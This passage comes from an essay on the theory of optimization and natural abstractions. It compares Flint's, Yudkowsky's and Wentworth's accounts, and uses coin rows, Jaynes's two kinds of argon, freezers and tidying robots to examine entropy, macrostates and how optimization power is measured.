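Flint names two differences from Yudkowsky. First, he considers whole systems that evolve under the laws of physics, while Yudkowsky assumes a mind with preferences acting on a separate world. Flint's example is a tree. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and can regrow after someone cuts it down at the base, but it doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Second, Flint's test is whether the system still reaches its target after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky asks how improbable the final state was.

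The second difference matters for single events. If ten coins land heads by chance, the outcome scores 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure for someone who wanted heads. There is no optimizing system by Flint's test, because if somebody turns one coin to tails, it stays tails.

One reviewer of Flint's essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is disturbed but stays inside its basin is still in a state from which it reaches the target. Without the condition, the definition reduces to the standard notion of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, a connection Flint himself points out. The reviewer is right provided that the basin includes the states produced by every disturbance we have in mind, including damage to the machinery. Under Flint's definition, an optimizing system is then one in which many starting states lead to comparatively few final ones.

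### Shrinking under reversible dynamics

Flint applies his definition to closed systems, but a closed system with reversible dynamics cannot turn many microstates into fewer. In his example, builders are sealed in a chamber with food and materials. Very few arrangements of the bricks and timber match the blueprint, but a complete microstate also includes the air the builders' work has warmed and the food they have digested. Because the dynamics are reversible, there must be at least as many complete final microstates as starting ones. Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, concludes more generally that optimization can reduce the entropy of only part of a system.

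We can derive the same result with coins. One row of ten coins is in an unknown arrangement, and a second row is blank, meaning all ten show tails. We swap the first coin of one row with the first coin of the other, then the second coins, and so on down the rows. The procedure is reversible because repeating it restores the original arrangement.

| | Possible states of the first row | Possible states of the second row | Possible states of both together |
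|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| After the swap | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Considered alone, the first row behaves like an optimizing system. Its basin contains all 1,024 arrangements and its target contains one. If somebody turns over some of its coins before the swap, the row still ends up blank. The swap does not change the number of possible states of both rows together.

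The blank row makes this possible. If both rows started in unknown arrangements, there would be 1,048,576 possible states, and a reversible procedure would take no two of them to the same final state. The first row is blank in 1,024 of the possible states, so exactly 1,024 starting states would end with that row blank, or one in 1,024, the same as by chance.

The swap works only once, because afterwards the second row is no longer blank. If somebody then disturbs the first row, swapping again brings back the original unknown arrangement. Clearing a completely scrambled row a hundred times takes a thousand blank coins. A system that keeps correcting disturbances therefore needs a continuing supply of something in a known, low-entropy state. Food provides this for Flint's builders, and sunlight provides it for a tree.

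Flint discusses this limitation in terms of the long run, in which any sealed system exhausts its power source and decays into a uniform gas. Strictly speaking, then, there are no permanent optimizing systems. He suggests either stipulating an external power source or requiring only that the system tend towards its target up to some time T. He does not consider the objection very serious, since physicists routinely describe a thermostat without mentioning the heat death of the universe. That is reasonable for the long run, but the coin example shows that the accounting matters from the first correction onwards. The external power source is the more informative repair because it identifies where the blanks come from. A time limit alone does not allow a closed system to merge microstates, even briefly.

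*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (Altair, 2022) discusses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change according to a fixed rule. If the grid is finite and the rule is reversible, every pattern must eventually return to its starting point. Altair adds in a comment that long-term optimization is then impossible, because the system visits all the states it can reach equally often. Conway's Game of Life, the automaton that alignment researchers have used most often, is not reversible. Different patterns can turn into the same one, and objects often vanish. Many states can therefore become few without any record or waste heat, which makes the Game of Life a misleading model of the physical requirements of optimization.

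An optimizer that already knows how the coins in a row lie can clear them without a blank row. Suppose the second row is already an exact copy of the first. We can turn over each coin in the first row whose copy shows heads, which leaves the first row blank and the second unchanged. The pair has 1,024 possible states both before and after. Daniel C counts this as a separate way to optimize, alongside releasing waste heat and storing the disorder in the optimizer's own memory. Making the copy takes ten blank coins, however, so in Daniel C's account an optimizer's unused memory limits how much more disorder it can absorb.

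A 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd relates knowledge to entropy reduction more generally. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it by comparing policies that receive information about the initial state with "blind" policies that receive none. A policy can reduce entropy by at most the largest reduction any blind policy can achieve, plus the mutual information between the policy's action and the initial state. For example, earplugs reduce noise blindly, while noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

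The coin swap is a blind policy, since it clears the first row without anyone looking at it. If we have no blank coins and can only turn coins over, a blind policy cannot reduce the entropy, and by the theorem each bit of reduction requires at least one bit of information about the coins. Someone who sees four of the ten coins can remove at most 4 bits of entropy, by turning those four to tails.

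## Where the views conflict: who chooses the macrostates, and how states are counted

Wentworth expects any capable observer of a gas to arrive at the same macrostates. Yudkowsky groups outcomes by what someone prefers, and Flint groups them by a target set that someone names. They therefore disagree about whether the world or the observer determines the macrostates. Yudkowsky's and Flint's theories of optimization also need a measure, because a set of states is small only relative to some way of counting them.

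### A mind that cares about one particle

In a conversation with Wentworth in February 2024, the alignment researcher Martín Soto objected that pressure is a useful concept only for those who care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cares only about the position of one particle would sort the microstates of the gas by where that particle is. Knowing the pressure would not help them, because the particle can be anywhere in the box at any pressure.

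Wentworth replied that observers can't track whatever partition they like. Because of chaos and the finite precision of instruments, someone who measures the gas now and wants to predict the particle's position much later can do no better than use pressure, volume and temperature. He allowed an exception for someone who cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the position. No summary helps them because they can do no better than guess.

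Each of them is partly right. In a gas at equilibrium, the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so only the box's size and shape help predict its later position. The person in Soto's example needs only part of the usual summary. A goal can make some predictable variables irrelevant, but it cannot make other variables predictable.

Soto restated Wentworth's position in two steps: an observer's sensors determine which microstates it can tell apart, and the observer then chooses how much of that information to discard. An observer with different sensors might therefore end up with different summary variables, which makes natural abstractions depend on the observer. Wentworth agreed.

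Wentworth doubts this will matter much for advanced AI. In some games, players learn the winning conditions only late, and until then they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. He thinks such goals reward general intelligence, and that a generally intelligent agent learns many abstractions and picks up others when it needs them. Even if an AI system came to care about some pattern of molecules, he expects he could understand the concept once he paid attention to it.

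A reader objected that Wentworth had conflated finding a regularity in one's own observations with understanding a concept that another mind formed for an unknown purpose. The two differ because the other mind's concept may rest on many layers of other concepts. This is a fair criticism of the gas as a model, because a gas has one short summary and no layers of concepts between that summary and the molecules. The model therefore makes translation between minds look easier than it may be.

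### Two kinds of argon

In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) shows how much can depend on an observer's instruments. He imagines two kinds of argon that are identical except that only one dissolves in a metal nobody has discovered yet. He puts a mole of the first kind in the left half of a box and a mole of the second in the right half, at the same temperature and pressure, then removes the wall between them.

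For an observer who can tell the two kinds apart, the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. With two moles, that is 11.5 J/K, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits. This is one bit per atom, because the observer used to know which half each atom was in and no longer does. For an observer who cannot tell them apart, the box contains two moles of argon both before and after, so the entropy does not change, even though the atoms and their motion are the same in both cases.

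Jaynes argues that neither is mistaken, because each figure correctly predicts the work its user can obtain. Once someone discovers the metal, they can make a piston that lets the second kind of argon through and blocks the first. The first kind then pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box, which yields up to 1.7 kilojoules at 300 K. Another piston, which blocks the second kind and lets the first through, yields the same amount. The total, about 3.5 kilojoules, is the temperature multiplied by 11.5 J/K. Without such pistons, nobody can get any work from the mixing.

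An observer who didn't know there were two kinds of argon would think the pistons had broken the second law, because heat from the surroundings would have turned entirely into work while the argon seemed unchanged to them. Jaynes therefore limits the law to what people can achieve reproducibly by manipulating the variables they have chosen. McGlynn (2025) considers Jaynes's treatment of the problem logically consistent.

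Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object to Jaynes's wider view that entropy measures an observer's ignorance. They write that this view has the absurd implication that an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. The objection is valid against the idea that ignorance causes melting, but the argon example doesn't depend on that idea. Once an observer has chosen the variables, the number of microstates in each macrostate is a fact, and so is the work that someone controlling those variables can extract.

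The example also partly supports Wentworth. If the two kinds of argon never turn into each other, the amount of each is a conserved quantity, and it was conserved before anybody could measure it. Discovering the metal adds a variable to the observer's list without making the old ones wrong. But before the discovery, the observer has no reason to include that variable, and a mind that had always had the metal would use a finer partition than ours.

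### Macrostates that predict their own future

In Shalizi and Moore's account, macrostates depend on both the observer and the world. The observer first chooses what to measure, which gives an initial partition of the microstates. The observer then groups together whole histories of measurements that give the same probabilities for all future measurements. These groups, called causal states, form the coarsest partition that predicts the chosen measurements as well as the full history does, and each initial choice has only one such partition.

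The procedure sometimes produces a finer partition than the initial one. A magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields it experienced earlier, so the present field alone is a poor predictor of the response. Adding the magnet's present magnetization removes the need for its history. The procedure can also produce a coarser partition. If a litre of gas is held at a fixed temperature and the small fluctuations in its pressure and energy are measured once a year, no reading helps predict the next, so all the readings fall into a single class. For an ideal gas near equilibrium, the present pressure, volume and temperature are already enough to predict their future values, so the procedure leaves these variables unchanged.

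Shalizi and Moore also calculate how much of the information in different descriptions of a system helps to predict their later values. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying this energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87 percent, help to predict its value a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the microstate even a nanosecond later.

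A partition can let us predict future macrostates without being useful. For example, if we put all microstates into a single macrostate, we can predict with certainty that the system will stay in it. Shalizi and Moore rule this out by starting from a choice of measurements, which they accept is subjective: "Nature has no preferred questions." They also ask why temperature is a good variable for almost every system, and say they know of no answer. Wentworth's hypothesis is in effect a proposed answer, since it implies that most observers who start with different measurements will still need temperature.

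### Would different learners find the same variables?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds share abstractions mainly because the minds are alike. Its main example is a grid of 36 black or white pixels. Two agents see the whole grid, can flip any pixel and have the same limited memory. One earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for a white outer rim and a black inner square. The first would presumably develop the concept of a top half and the second the concept of a rim.

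The example is convincing for this grid, but the grid, unlike a gas, loses no information. A pixel keeps its colour until an agent changes it, so nothing in the environment favours one summary over another, and all the concepts have to come from the agents' goals.

A defender of the hypothesis replies that different sensors may delay convergence, but that capable minds can overcome this, as people did when they learned to use infrared light and radio waves. Different goals and constraints should not prevent convergence, provided that they reward general-purpose capabilities and the agents acquire them. If such agents still failed to converge, the defender says, the hypothesis would be false. The defender grants that an agent could do without natural abstractions, but only with enormous amounts of computation or data.

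Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, criticizes the gas example. To count the microstates of a gas, physicists divide the continuous space of positions and momenta into cells, and classical physics does not determine the size of the cells. She concludes that different observers could arrive at different macrostates. This does not follow from cell size alone, because halving every cell doubles the count for every macrostate, which adds one bit to each entropy but leaves the macrostates unchanged. Her argument is stronger for the choice of variables, since Jaynes's argon example has two valid partitions.

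Stakenborg also suggests why researchers have found similar representations in different neural networks. The networks learn from photographs and text that people made with instruments built around human senses. They may therefore be converging on a human view of the world, and a network trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics might develop quite different concepts. This is a good reason not to treat the similarity as evidence about all possible minds.

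In a reply to her essay, one reader described experiments that support neither side fully. A network that could memorize its training text reached 97 percent accuracy on it, but learned nothing that carried over to new material. With a text too large to memorize, the same design reached only 42.75 percent, but its concepts applied to novels outside its training text. Shuffling the text removed 95 percent of the signal, so the network had learned from the order of events or words. The results suggest that limited memory pushes learners towards general concepts, as Wentworth supposes, but they do not show that learners with different senses would find the same ones.

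A simulated gas would provide a more direct test. One learner could receive only the force on the walls, another a blurred image of the density, and a third the speeds of the few molecules that escape through a small hole. Each would have limited memory and learn to predict its own readings far ahead, in many boxes with different energies, volumes and numbers of molecules. Researchers could then check whether the variables inside one learner can be calculated from those inside another. If Wentworth is right, they can be, at least where the readings depend on the same conserved quantities. If capable learners predicted equally well but one's variables could not be calculated from another's, his view would be wrong even for gases.

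A second run could measure how much the sensors matter by including two kinds of molecule that only some of the sensors can distinguish. A third could vary the learners' goals. The researchers would have to define "capable" in advance, using a test other than convergence, since otherwise a defender could dismiss any learner that failed to converge as not general enough.

### Preferences and targets

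No experiment on coins could show whether heads are better than tails, so Yudkowsky's partition depends on the observer, or the mind under study, in a way that Wentworth's is not supposed to.

Flint's target set depends partly on our choice and partly on the system's behavior. We name the target, but the system must tend towards it, which we can check by disturbing the system and watching what it does. More than one target can pass this check. If a row of ten coins always ends with no heads, it also always ends with at most one head, so the set of 11 arrangements with at most one head qualifies as a target, as does the set containing only the arrangement with no heads. We also decide what to include in the system. In the earlier coin swap, the first row alone qualifies as an optimizing system, but the two rows together do not.

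Wentworth's argument does imply a limit on which preferences anyone can satisfy. Someone might want molecule #57 to be in the left half of its box an hour from now. If it ends up there, Yudkowsky's measure gives a score of one bit, but chaos prevents anyone from arranging this by adjusting the gas beforehand. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests looking for a theorem that agents can do no better than chance at a goal unless they can express it in natural abstractions.

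Such a theorem would need an exception for agents that change the system, because a capable optimizer may create some of the macrostates it needs. For example, someone could hold the molecule in a trap, much as Jun and colleagues held their fluorescent particle, and its position would then stay predictable. Jaynes's pistons similarly give the experimenter control of a variable that previously made no difference to anyone.

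### The freezer and the chess player

People who agree on the target may still disagree about how small it is. Freezing one mole of water (18 grams) at 273 K removes 6,010 joules of heat, so the water's entropy falls by 6,010/273, or 22 J/K. One bit is 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K, so this is a decrease of 2.3 × 10²⁴ bits, or 3.8 bits per molecule.

A chess player who makes 40 moves, with about 35 legal options each time, narrows the possibilities by at most 205 bits. If we count microstates, a freezer achieves the same reduction by freezing 54 molecules of water, so freezing a tray of water would count as far more optimization than any feat of planning.

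Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap but not the freezer, which turns water into ice from a wide range of starting temperatures and does so again after someone leaves the door open. Calling the freezer an optimizing system is reasonable. The comparison with the chess player is absurd entirely because of the measure.

Flint's definition requires the target to be smaller than the basin but doesn't specify how to measure size. For a grid of cells, we can count patterns. For positions and momenta, the usual measure is volume, but the volume of a set of states never shrinks in an isolated system. In a system that can release heat, the volume depends almost entirely on molecular disorder. The definition therefore needs a coarser measure. If we distinguish only "ice" from "water" and weight them equally, the freezer achieves one bit of optimization.

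One proposal in a discussion of Yudkowsky's measure was to use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of the state. This would make the measure less dependent on the observer, because an ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it. But for nearly all the microstates in a simply described macrostate, the shortest description is about as long as the Boltzmann entropy in bits, so the freezer would still score higher.

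### Two buttons and a baseline

A participant in the same discussion objected that Yudkowsky's score ignores how hard an outcome was to reach. Pressing a button that produces the best possible world by your preferences scores vastly more than pressing the one beside it that produces a taco, although both are equally easy to press. Getting a taco is also much easier in Berkeley than in a desert, but a score based on all possible outcomes is the same in both places.

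Yudkowsky can answer that optimization power describes only the result and that difficulty is a separate quantity. He measures intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. This is consistent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the division would make the person who pressed the button look extraordinarily intelligent, even though whoever built it did nearly all the work.

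A better reply replaces the count of all possible outcomes with a baseline, a probability distribution over what would happen without the optimizer. With the buttons already in place, the baseline could be a random press. The best world then has a probability of one half and scores one bit, while the taco scores zero because every available outcome is at least as good. The gap between the buttons, which was enormous under the original count, is now one bit.

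Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. Understanding the robot does not change this baseline, which describes the room without it. This answers critics who had worried that a person who fully understood the robot would expect a tidy room and so give the robot no credit. Greater confidence that the room would otherwise stay untidy raises the score.

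The baseline rightly makes the measure depend on circumstances. On a porch at −10 °C the water would freeze anyway, so a freezer there scores close to zero. In a kitchen at 20 °C, however, the freezer again scores far above any chess player. The chance that the water freezes by itself is roughly e to the power −W/kT, where W is the least work that could produce the ice, about 500 joules. That gives about 1.8 × 10²³ bits, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. The critic who proposed the two buttons had already argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

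Controlled experiments can settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could prepare many similar rooms, put the robot in half of them, and count how many of the others become tidy. An 11-bit score would take several thousand runs to confirm. Scores of hundreds of bits are too large to confirm by counting, so researchers would have to calculate them from a model of the baseline and test that model on more probable outcomes.

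More runs cannot determine whether researchers should record a room only as "tidy" or "untidy", or record the position of every sock. Researchers could choose between such measures by checking which scores predict performance elsewhere. For example, a robot's score in some rooms might predict how well it tidies unfamiliar rooms or does other tasks. The freezer's 10²⁴ bits predict that it can freeze more water, but not that it can do unrelated tasks such as playing chess.
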